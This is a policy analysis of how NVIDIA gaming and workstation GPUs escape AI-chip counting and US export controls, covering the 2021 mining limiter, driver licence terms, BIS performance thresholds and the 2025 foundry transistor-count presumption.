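NVIDIA has a clear motive to make fewer RTX 5090s, but there is no published figure for how many GB202 dies it has moved to professional cards. On 18 October 2026, two days before Reuters reported the Chinese orders, HardverFokusz reported NVIDIA's denial that it was ending the RTX 5090. The denial is probably true, since a company has little to gain from lying about a card that people can look for in shops, but NVIDIA could keep the RTX 5090 on sale and still make far fewer of them.

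Retail prices would not settle the question either. Four days earlier, the same site had reported that AMD and NVIDIA were raising graphics card prices. A shortage of dies could cause that, but so could more expensive memory. The timing also doesn't fit a diversion to the RTX PRO 5500 particularly well, because commercial deliveries of that card had not begun. Better evidence would be NVIDIA's quarterly shipments of each card, compared with the number of GB202 wafers TSMC had finished a few months before.

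### Where a count would put these cards

Counting cards by their intended market would give an inaccurate total for AI accelerators. The RTX PRO 5500 is labeled a workstation card, so a count of data-center cards alone would miss all of the 3 million that NVIDIA might make in 2027, even if AI companies bought most of them to run models. Counting every workstation card as an AI accelerator would make the total too high, since some owners use them for design or film.

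NVIDIA's accounts might provide a rough warning of sales on this scale. At $11,400 each, 3 million cards in a year would bring in about $8.6 billion a quarter, compared with $7.2 billion for all of NVIDIA's sales outside data centers in the quarter to July 2026. NVIDIA would receive less than the buyer's price, but the increase would still stand out if it reported the cards under professional visualization. It could also report them as data-center sales because of who bought them, and they would then be hard to detect in a total more than ten times as large.

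## Hardware and driver limits on gaming cards, tested by cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming cards in bulk years before AI companies did. Miners use computers to verify transactions on a shared ledger and receive new coins in return. Until 2022, miners of Ether, the Ethereum network's currency, did this by making huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. GPUs suit this work because they can make many guesses at once. In 2017, NVIDIA's sales categories did not show how many gaming cards were going to miners. In 2021, the company tried to limit the mining performance of new gaming cards, but miners got around the limit.

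### Mining sales inside gaming revenue

In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered NVIDIA to pay $5.5 million for not telling investors how much mining had contributed to its growth. The order concerns two quarters of NVIDIA's fiscal year 2018, from May to October 2017. Gaming revenue rose 52% year over year in the first of these and 25% in the second. During 2017, the price of Ether rose from less than $10 to nearly $800.

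Some of NVIDIA's sales staff, especially in China, believed miners accounted for much of the new demand for gaming cards. Internal estimates also suggested that mining was a significant factor in the growth. NVIDIA left this out of its reports for both quarters and first disclosed it in February 2018. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

NVIDIA sorted its revenue by how it designed and marketed each product, so a gaming card counted as gaming even if a miner bought it. It had also launched a separate line of cryptomining processors (CMPs), partly to protect the supply of cards for gamers, and it reported those sales under another heading. NVIDIA told investors that mining was important to sales under that heading but did not say so for gaming. The SEC found that this gave the false impression that mining had little effect on gaming revenue.

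CMP sales gave a minimum for miners' purchases of NVIDIA hardware, because buyers had little other reason to want a CMP, but they left out gaming cards bought for mining. NVIDIA's data-center sales are likewise an incomplete measure of AI hardware, because they leave out gaming cards bought for AI.

The order does not give mining's share of gaming revenue. If miners had caused all the growth, they would have accounted for 34% of gaming revenue in the first quarter and 20% in the second. The real share could be lower, since gamers may have spent more too, or higher if miners had left fewer cards for gamers to buy. NVIDIA couldn't determine the share from its own records because it couldn't track which gaming cards went to miners.

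The penalty was less than 0.1% of NVIDIA's $9.7 billion revenue that year. It was for misleading investors, not for selling to miners, and the order did not require NVIDIA to find out how customers used its cards. But the sales staff noticed the change as it happened, so an inspector might learn more from NVIDIA's internal estimates than from its published accounts.

### The mining limit of 2021

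The first CMPs had not kept miners away from gaming cards, so NVIDIA combined a new CMP line with a technical limit on a gaming card. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), published on 18 February, announced that the driver software that controls the RTX 3060, a gaming card due a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The new CMPs could not do graphics, so they were useless to gamers.

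The limit did not affect cards already on sale. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* pointed out that owners of earlier RTX 30 cards could keep mining with older drivers. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* raised the more basic objection that miners needed to defeat the limit in only one driver, which every RTX 3060 could then use. NVIDIA's press office answered that the limit did not depend on the driver alone, because the chip and the card's firmware (its built-in software) also took part in a secure check.

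AnandTech's doubts were justified. Miners had overcome the limit by mid-March, less than three weeks after the launch. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* described a card making 45 million guesses per second, the top of its normal range, compared with 20 to 25 million under the limit. The evidence was thin, a leaked picture and a Vietnamese Facebook group, but NVIDIA released a revised limit in May for new RTX 3060s and several faster cards. Miners recovered part of the speed within a few months and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the main reason for the limit.

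A year's delay may have been useful to NVIDIA during a temporary card shortage. The limits in an AI agreement would need to last much longer, possibly against governments with far more resources than miners.

An AI limit of this kind would also be harder to design. Ethereum mining used a single algorithm that a driver could recognise. AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, but so does the AI software that NVIDIA offers gamers to sharpen game images. A driver could look for unusual patterns, such as tensor cores running at full speed for days, but developers could change their programs to avoid detection. Such a check would also restrict people running AI models at home, whom NVIDIA wants as customers.

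A card can slow down a number format without having to detect which program is running. NVIDIA already does this on the RTX 4090, whose tensor cores run at half rate when they keep 32-bit running totals, as they do in training. Games lose little because they rarely need those totals.

### The licence's ban on data centers

NVIDIA also restricts gaming cards through their driver licence. Under the February 2025 version, GeForce software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". Users also may not offer commercial hosting with the software or bypass its technical limits. A user who breaks the terms automatically loses the licence and must stop using the driver and destroy all copies.

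The data center ban applies only to the driver. Under an older GeForce licence on NVIDIA's website, NVIDIA sells the hardware but only licenses the software. That licence also allowed blockchain processing, the kind of work miners do, in data centers. NVIDIA later tried to slow mining through its drivers, and the current licence has no blockchain exception.

Enforcing the ban depends on users' cooperation. The licence does not define "datacenter", so it is unclear whether eight servers in a university machine room would count. Users agree to give NVIDIA information to verify their compliance, but NVIDIA must first know whom to ask. On Windows, the licence lets NVIDIA collect details of the computer's GPU and processor during installation. This probably reveals little about AI clusters, which usually run Linux.

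In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention customers who connected large numbers of gaming GPUs for AI training in breach of NVIDIA's terms. They suggest NVIDIA might benefit from monitoring how customers use its chips, because it could then restrict each product to its intended market.

The licence still has some effect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, gives it as one reason organisations often keep consumer chips out of data centers. The licence is likely to work best on large companies that NVIDIA can sue or refuse to supply. A small Chinese laboratory that buys converted cards from a workshop has much less to fear.

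### How hard each limit is to reverse

A technical limit is harder to ignore than a contract, but how well it works depends largely on where NVIDIA puts it. The RTX 4090 has no NVLink, and a workshop can't add it by changing the board. The L40S and RTX 6000 Ada also lack NVLink, so this limit doesn't distinguish gaming cards from the other products that use the AD102 die.

Two RTX 6000 Adas can send data directly to each other over PCIe. NVIDIA's driver disables this on the RTX 4090, so data sent between two of those cards has to pass through the computer's main memory. Independent programmers restored direct transfers in 2024, about 18 months after the card's launch.

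The half rate in training has lasted much longer. It dates from 2018, and nobody seems to have published a way to remove it, although the much higher price of the RTX 6000 Ada gives people a reason to try. This suggests that NVIDIA sets the half rate with fuses or well-protected firmware, but the company has not said which.

| Type of limit | Example | What reversing it takes | How well it has held |
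|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Ban on data-center use | Ignoring the terms | Some buyers have broken it |
| Driver | No direct transfers between RTX 4090s | One workaround that other owners can copy | About 18 months |
| Driver, firmware and chip together | Mining limit on RTX 30 cards | One workaround that other owners can copy | Less than three weeks at first; about a year for full speed after the revision |
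| Fuses | Disabled SMs and probably the half rate | Physical work on every die, if it is possible at all | No widely known reversal |

For an agreement covering many thousands of cards, the important difference between a driver limit and a blown fuse is whether a workaround can spread. Once someone has bypassed a driver limit, other owners can download the workaround, whereas someone who managed to repair a blown fuse inside one die would have to repeat the work on each additional die.

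NVIDIA can change its licence or driver after selling a card, but it can't restore a blown fuse if a limit turns out to be too strict. Some of the factory methods in the patent by Van Dyke and colleagues are reversible, however, so an inspector would need to know which method NVIDIA had used before treating a limit as permanent.

### Letting each chip talk to only a few others

None of these limits stops an owner from connecting thousands of gaming cards through ordinary network equipment. A fixed-group design would prevent this by letting each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small set of chips chosen in advance. A gamer with one or two cards might never notice the restriction, but a company with 20,000 cards could not easily combine them into one training cluster.

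In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, asked the public for technical solutions of this kind. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) raised the possibility of exempting controlled chips if their makers could keep them out of large training clusters. The request covered controlled AI hardware in general and did not single out gaming cards.

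BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI accelerators, together with its processors and network cards. The accelerators could communicate quickly with one another, but in at least one direction, data could move between the product and anything outside it at no more than 1 GB/s. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature. The secret key would sit in a tamperproof part of the chip, so an outsider couldn't join the group by copying the software. A group of two or four would be enough for most gaming PCs.

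According to BIS, the same rule stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict. NVIDIA had responded to the 2022 controls by making accelerators with slower links for China, but buyers could still connect large numbers of them. A fixed group would instead limit how many chips can work together at full speed.

BIS had received 41 comments on the whole rule when the comment period closed in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues later discussed both a fixed group and an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips. An adjustable cap would let a regulator relax the limit for a trusted buyer, but it would also give an attacker a setting to change.

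If a buyer divided 64 RTX 4090s into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of a 13-billion-parameter model, each group would have 26 GB of gradients to share with the others after every step. At 1 GB/s, sending them once would take roughly 26 seconds, while the 64 cards in the MEPipe tests finished an entire step in less than six seconds.

The buyer could avoid much of this delay by having the groups exchange results less often. If they did so once every 100 steps, 26 seconds of communication would add only about 4% to nearly ten minutes of computing. The model might learn less from each step, but the limit would no longer be the main obstacle. Smaller groups would make training more awkward, because each could hold only part of the model.

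Gaming cards are also harder to isolate than the product in BIS's example, whose maker could control the network cards and therefore all data leaving the box. A gaming card has no network connection of its own. It exchanges data with the rest of the PC over PCIe, and it can't easily detect whether that data came from a game on the local disk or from a GPU in another building.

NVIDIA could cap PCIe bandwidth at 1 GB/s, but filling an RTX 4090's memory would then take 24 seconds instead of less than one, and games that load scenery during play would run worse. It could also make the card check the PC's processor and network card, but many other manufacturers would have to cooperate. Owners would need a way to register a card again after selling it or replacing part of the PC, and a smuggler might misuse that process.

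The design would also take time. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy memo from rebuilding.tech, includes fixed groups and bandwidth limits among its options and says that some enforcement mechanisms may need years of research. Cards that people already own would not be covered unless they could be retrofitted.

### Inference needs few connected chips

Even a fixed group that worked perfectly would do little to limit inference. An RTX 4090 running the 13-billion-parameter model produces at most about 131 tokens per second. As text, that is less than a kilobyte per second, so a 1 GB/s limit would allow more than a million times the necessary traffic.

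Making the groups smaller might not stop people from running larger models either. If two groups divided the 13-billion-parameter model by layer, one would have to send 5,120 numbers, or about 10 KB, to the other for each token. A 1 GB/s link could carry the data for nearly 100,000 tokens per second. Larger models require more data per token, but usually not enough to make 1 GB/s a serious obstacle.

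A supporter could reply that the design is only meant to prevent large training runs. BIS asked about training but not inference, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that governance should focus on the few frontier developers, who typically use very large numbers of advanced chips. This is a good reply if an agreement covers only the training of new frontier models and NVIDIA has built the limit into its gaming dies permanently, but it fails if the agreement also restricts how many copies of an existing model someone can run.

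Offline licensing would also cover inference, because it disables any chip without an up-to-date licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing AI chips could support a basic version within a year, through a firmware update, if they have certain fairly common security features. Applying it to gaming cards would mean issuing and renewing licences for a vast number of private owners, most of whom only want to play games. US lawmakers have shown little interest in regulating gaming cards this way. The draft Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported AI chips, explicitly excludes consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

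## The US export test of being designed or marketed for data centers

NVIDIA sells the same die under several names, and since October 2023 the name has affected whether it may ship the product to China. A rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published that month sorts chips partly by speed and partly by whether the seller designed or marketed them "for use in datacenters". A data-center card can therefore need a licence even when a faster gaming card with the same die does not.

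### The October 2023 thresholds

BIS first restricted exports of AI accelerators in October 2022. Over the next year it learned that some chips outside those limits could train AI models almost as well, so it wrote new limits based on TPP and performance density. With a TPP limit alone, a buyer could have replaced one large restricted chip with several smaller ones, so the density limit also covers small chips that do a lot of AI arithmetic for their size.

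The rule has two levels. A chip belongs to the upper level, 3A090.a on the US control list, if it has either of these:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

It belongs to the lower level, 3A090.b, if it has either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Note 2 to the list excludes any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not designed or marketed for data centers. The next table shows what an exporter needed to ship a chip to China.

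| Performance | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notification to BIS |
| TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Nothing under this entry |
| Lower level | Notification to BIS | Nothing under this entry |
| Below both levels | Nothing under this entry | Nothing under this entry |

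BIS reviewed licence applications for China with a presumption of denial, so a product that needed a licence had probably lost that market.

The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence for its own classification. To calculate TPP, BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its brochures. For density, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) counts the area of the whole logic die, including its built-in memory but not HBM. Switching off part of a die therefore lowers its density, because the speed falls and the area stays the same.

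### The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti

AD104, a smaller die from the same generation as AD102, shows the effect of the data-center test most clearly. It measures about 294.5 mm², and NVIDIA uses it in both a small data-center card, the L4, and a gaming card, the RTX 4070 Ti.

The L4 has 232 active tensor cores, each doing 512 8-bit operations per clock cycle at 2.04 GHz. That comes to 242 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 242 × 8 = 1,936. Dividing the TPP by the die area gives a density of about 6.6, which puts the L4 in the upper level. NVIDIA sells the card for data centers, so exporting it to China required a licence.

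The RTX 4070 Ti has 240 active tensor cores and a higher clock speed of 2.61 GHz. It reaches about 321 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 2,566 and a density of 8.7. It exceeds the L4 on both of BIS's measures, but Note 2 excludes it because it is a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800. If NVIDIA had slowed it to the L4's 242 trillion operations per second, both cards would have had a TPP of 1,936 and a density of 6.6, and still only the L4 would have needed a licence.

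The cards differ in ways that matter to a data center. The L4 has 24 GB of memory, twice as much as the RTX 4070 Ti, and draws 72 W instead of 285 W. These differences gave BIS some reason to worry more about the L4, but neither memory size nor power is part of the October 2023 test.

### Seven cards from two dies

Applying the 2023 rule to the other Ada cards gives equally uneven results.

| Card | Die | TPP | Density | Needed for China |
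|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Ti | AD104 | 2,566 | 8.7 | Nothing under this entry |
| L4 | AD104 | 1,936 | 6.6 | Licence |
| RTX 4090D | AD102 | 4,707 | 7.7 | Nothing under this entry |
| RTX 4090 | AD102 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 6000 Ada | AD102 | 5,828 | 9.6 | Notification, if BIS accepted that it was not for data centers |
| L40 | AD102 | 2,896 | 4.8 | Notification |
| L40S | AD102 | 5,864 | 9.6 | Licence |

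The L40 is about 50% faster than the L4 on BIS's measure, but it had the easier route to China because its performance density is lower. The L40's half rate puts it below the 5.92 threshold, while the L4, with a die less than half the size, is above it.

A wafer of AD102 dies could therefore become cards in all three legal categories, and TSMC can't tell which from the wafer.

The October 2023 rule gave foundries a warning sign based on a chip's physical features. If a customer based in China ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry was to treat the order as probably needing a licence until it learned otherwise. AD102 has more than 50 billion transistors but no HBM, so an identical design from a Chinese company would not have triggered this warning.

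### Was the RTX 4090 covered?

People disagreed in late 2023 about whether the rule applied to the RTX 4090. It did, because Note 2 excludes a gaming card only if its TPP is also below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285. Anyone who remembered only the data center test would have thought the card was exempt.

NVIDIA's statements to investors may have added to the confusion. On 17 October 2023 it listed the RTX 4090 among the products the rule would affect. A week later it said the government had brought the licence requirement forward for several products, but did not list the RTX 4090 among them. The earlier date applied only to products with a TPP of at least 4,800 that NVIDIA had designed or marketed for data centers. The rule still covered the RTX 4090, but only from the original start date of 17 November.

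BIS had created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities", so the rule was not strictly a ban on the RTX 4090. An exporter with a written purchase order could notify BIS before the first shipment to China. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to decide whether to let the exporter use the exception or require a licence. The exception did not cover military users.

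NAC was poorly suited to ordinary gaming sales, however. BIS allowed only one end user per notification and did not let a distributor be a party to it. NVIDIA's partners normally sell gaming cards through distributors and shops to thousands of people whose names they don't know in advance. A laboratory ordering 500 cards could fill in the form much more easily than a shop, but was also more likely to want the cards for AI. BIS could still object to such an order, because its review considered the quantity, buyer and intended use.

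An approval covered only the exporter that had applied for it, and BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips. In April 2024, BIS moved the transactions that needed no notification, including transfers within China, to a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) (BIS, 2024). BIS would therefore not have received a notification each time an RTX 4090 was transferred within China.

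### How NVIDIA made the RTX 4090D

NVIDIA avoided the notification process by making a slightly slower card, the RTX 4090D, which it released in China at the end of December 2023. It reduced the number of active SMs from 128 to 114, leaving 456 tensor cores, and kept the clock speed at 2.52 GHz:

456 × 512 × 2.52 billion ≈ 588 trillion 8-bit operations per second

The TPP is about 4,707, or 98% of the limit. At the same clock speed, 116 SMs would also have stayed under the limit, with a TPP of about 4,789, so NVIDIA left a small margin.

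The RTX 4090D's density is still 7.7, well above the 5.92 threshold, so NVIDIA would have needed a licence to sell the same chip as a data-center card. Once its TPP fell below 4,800, the card was outside the rule only because it was not designed or marketed for data centers.

An owner could push the card back over the limit by raising its clock speed about 2%. That probably wouldn't change its legal status, because BIS assumes the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. The missing SMs are harder to recover if NVIDIA disabled them with fuses. The 11% cut in SMs fits the roughly 10% loss of speed in AI tests.

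### How BIS judges design and marketing

BIS has published very little about how it applies the data-center test. The clearest guidance is in its FAQ on NAC notifications. An exporter must send a data sheet or other document showing how the item was designed and marketed, "in particular, whether it is designed or marketed for datacenter or ...". The exporter must also give the model number, TPP, density, quantity, value and expected use.

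A product's data sheet is easy to check and would settle most cases. NVIDIA's data sheets describe the L4 as a server card and the RTX 4070 Ti as a gaming card. NVIDIA's driver licence for gaming cards would be further evidence that it does not market them for data centers. But NVIDIA writes the data sheets and could describe a product differently without changing the chip.

In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how to "more specifically define" chips that are not for data centers, and how to limit the controls to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems.

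Workstation cards are the hardest to classify because the rule has no category for them and the FAQ mentions only data-center and consumer use. Under the wording of Note 2, a workstation card counts as a non-data-center product unless it is designed or marketed for data centers. The workstation and server editions of the RTX PRO 6000 have the same die and the same TPP of 8,000. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could have notified BIS about the workstation edition but would have needed a licence for the server edition.

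The slower RTX PRO 5000, with a TPP of 4,128, would have needed neither. But its performance density is about 5.5, so NVIDIA would have had to notify BIS if it had sold the card for data centers.

Being designed or marketed for data centers is enough to bring a card under the stricter treatment. NVIDIA calls the RTX PRO 5500 a workstation card, but large Chinese internet companies have reportedly ordered it by the million. BIS could treat sales on that scale as evidence of marketing for data centers, even if NVIDIA's data sheet describes a different use. BIS hasn't explained in its published guidance how much weight it gives to who the customers are.

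### Should the test stay?

IAPS recommended keeping the data-center test for now because chip designers can work around a technical definition. If BIS defined a gaming card as one with less than 48 GB of memory, for example, NVIDIA could design a card with just under that amount. A broad test of design and marketing gives officials more room to judge a product as a whole.

NVIDIA's products for China support this argument. The RTX 4090D has a TPP just under the limit, and NVIDIA designed two data-center cards around the lower thresholds. The L20 uses AD102 and does 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the lower level's threshold of 3.2. The L2 uses AD104 and has a TPP of 1,544, just under the threshold of 1,600. NVIDIA openly sold both cards for data centers, so it relied on the numerical limits rather than the marketing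 test.

The main objection to this test is that the seller decides how to market a card. Moving a card from one product line to another costs less than disabling part of a chip and can leave its AI performance unchanged. Marketing is also weak evidence of how a card is used, as the converted RTX 4090s in China show.

The test probably works best where NVIDIA can sell both gaming and data center cards, because it then has a commercial reason to keep gaming cards out of data centers. In China, the export rules have removed many of the more expensive cards that gaming cards would compete with. NVIDIA loses less there if AI companies buy its gaming or workstation cards, so it has less reason to keep the two markets apart.

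Abolishing the test without changing the thresholds would extend the controls to mid-range gaming cards. The RTX 4070, another AD104 gaming card, launched at $599 and has a TPP of about 1,865 and a density of 6.3. Without Note 2, it would have been in the same upper level as the H100. The US chip industry's trade association urged BIS to keep export controls narrowly tailored (SIA, 2024), and a rule that covered such cards would be hard to describe that way.

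BIS said it added Note 2 to keep the rule from covering more non-data-center chips over time. But the TPP limit of 4,800 is fixed, while gaming cards keep getting faster. In the RTX 40 series, only the top card exceeded it. The RTX 5080, the second-fastest card of the next series, has a TPP of about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would reach the limit. If one does, BIS will have to raise the limit or accept that the rule covers more of the gaming market.

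A better test might consider who buys a chip as well as how it is marketed. BIS already collects some information about buyers through NAC, which requires the exporter to name the end user and the expected use. Requiring this for every gaming card would be impractical, but large orders from cloud companies are few enough for officials to check.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The reported bandwidth limits of April 2025 had already made the data-center test less important, since they apparently covered the RTX 5090D, a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800.

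BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips going to China or Macau, if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Eligibility for case-by-case review doesn't depend on whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centers. The rule left that test in place, amending the parts of the regulations on reviewing applications but not those containing Note 2 and the NAC exception.

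Every GB202 card with published figures is well below both limits. If a card needs a licence, the exporter can ask for case-by-case review regardless of whether NVIDIA sells the card to gamers, designers or data centers.

One condition limits exports to China and Macau to half the number of units of the same product shipped to US customers. A card that NVIDIA sells only in China, such as the RTX 5090D, would therefore have an allowance of zero. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for exports from abroad, so a card assembled in Taiwan and shipped directly to China would not qualify. Sending it through the United States would add cost and require tests by an independent American laboratory.

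The applicant must also certify that making the product for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced generation for US users. This is hard to show for a shared die, because NVIDIA could have used the same wafers to make cards for American gamers or data centers. BIS would need NVIDIA's product allocations as well as TSMC's wafer count to judge whether US buyers had faced a shortage.

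### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS (2026) says its November 2026 rule on overseas data centers is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

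Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data center or across linked sites. That is about 760 H100s, 1,500 RTX PRO 6000s or 2,270 RTX 4090s.

This rule also covers how the cards are used, so two data centers with identical cards can need different permissions because of what they run and for whom. It can apply even after the sale, if a data center that had served other customers starts supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

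However, the use test doesn't fully replace the older one, because it covers only chips already on the control list. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) similarly bases the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies on the control list, specifically on upper-level chips and products containing them.

Under the 2023 wording of Note 2, 10,000 RTX 5080s in a foreign data center would not count toward the 12 million, although their combined TPP would be about 36 million. The November rule also amends the part of the regulations containing the control list, so an operator would need to check the current text before relying on that exclusion.

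The same classification matters for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the new rule adds a licence requirement because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters can avoid the requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A gaming card that is still on the control list, as the RTX 4090 was in 2023, would need a licence or an exception even if a buyer in Singapore wanted it only for gaming.

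The rules for foundries also still use the phrase "designed or marketed for data centers". Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that certain advanced chips meet that description.

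## The 2025 US rule that makes foundries presume a chip is for AI

The data-center test depends on how a company sells the finished product, which a foundry may not know when it ships the die. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule requires foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip they export is an upper-level AI chip, designed or marketed for data centers, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. This presumption is the closest existing law to counting AI chips at the foundry.

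The foundry rule is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule of the same week, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but it kept the foundry rule and made it stricter.

### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

In 2024 TechInsights, a research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules bar Huawei from buying such chips. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die.

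Sophgo could have passed for a genuine customer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* notes its ties to Bitmain, a well-known maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. Sophgo denied any direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report on its own investigation. The public allegations against it came from unnamed industry and government sources, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

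The number of dies is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the think tank CSIS, which heard from government officials that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies. The number of finished processors could be lower, because Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several 910Cs in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Those dies could easily have come from the old stock, so the finding is weak evidence about whether the new rule works.

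TSMC presumably knew how many of these dies it had made. It was wrong about who would use them, and a more accurate wafer count would not have corrected that mistake.

BIS's explanation of the rule describes buyers using shell companies to get advanced chips and calls the risk "not hypothetical", though it does not name the Huawei case. In a companion rule, BIS also added 16 companies to its list of restricted buyers, partly because they might pass chips to Huawei, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

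The older warning sign for foundries was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. That threshold turned out to be too high, because BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that did the packaging itself might have a contract that kept it from examining the design.

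### Which chips the rule covers

The rule covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or later processes, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. It sets no minimum speed, so the presumption initially applies to almost every modern phone and laptop processor as well as GPUs.

The presumption applies only to foundries and companies that package and test chips for others, so an AD104 die can count as a data-center chip when TSMC exports it and as an exempt gaming product when a board maker exports the finished RTX 4070 Ti.

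A company that can't overcome the presumption must follow the licensing rules for upper-level chips. In the 2025 version, these rules applied worldwide. The table that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published exempted the chips it was meant to cover, and BIS corrected it that February. BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement in November 2026, so the need for a licence may again depend on where the chip is going.

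### How to overcome the presumption

A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption with a statement from one of three parties.

| Who makes the statement | What it must show | Who qualified in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | TPP and performance density, indicating that the chip is not in the upper level | 33 approved companies, plus "authorised" designers from certain countries |
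| The foundry | A transistor count below the limit | A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| The packaging company | A transistor count below the limit | 24 approved companies |

The approved designers include NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a list of countries, most of which belong to international export control agreements. It can't be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have a parent company there. It must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

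The transistor limit applies to the whole package and rises over time if the package has no HBM:

- below 30 billion, with or without HBM
- below 35 billion for exports completed in 2027, without HBM
- below 40 billion for exports completed in 2029 or later, without HBM

The text gives no higher limit for 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion to continue, but a cautious foundry might want to ask.

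The HBM condition lets ordinary processors grow without raising the limit for chips built like the top AI accelerators. It makes no difference to AD102 or the other graphics dies that use GDDR.

### How a foundry counts transistors

Foundries don't need the designer's own transistor count. They can use an estimate based on two things they know:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

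The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. Designers rarely fill a die that tightly, so the estimated transistor count can be much too high. If the estimate is still below the limit, the foundry can be confident that the die passes.

The AD104 die has 35.8 billion transistors on about 294.5 mm², or roughly 122 million per square millimetre. If the process could fit 140 million per square millimetre, an illustrative figure, multiplying that density by the die's area would give an estimate of 41.2 billion, and the die would appear to exceed even the 2029 limit. For close cases, BIS lets the foundry estimate the real number from the chip's layout file with standard design software.

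The foundry or packager then adds up all the advanced logic dies in the package. Splitting a large chip into two dies doesn't help if they end up in the same package. But the count covers only one package, so someone could still put several packages on one board, each below the limit.

### Shared dies and the 30-billion limit

The next table applies the limits to six NVIDIA dies, using their actual transistor counts. None of them has HBM.

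| Die | Transistors | Example products | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion | Below 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB202 | 92.2 billion | RTX 5090, RTX PRO 5500 | No | No | No |
| AD102 | 76.3 billion | RTX 4090, L40 | No | No | No |
| AD103 | 45.9 billion | RTX 4080 | No | No | No |
| AD104 | 35.8 billion | RTX 4070 Ti, L4 | No | No | Yes |
| GB205 | 31.1 billion | RTX 5070 | No | Yes | Yes |
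| GA102 | 28.3 billion | RTX 3090 Ti, A40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

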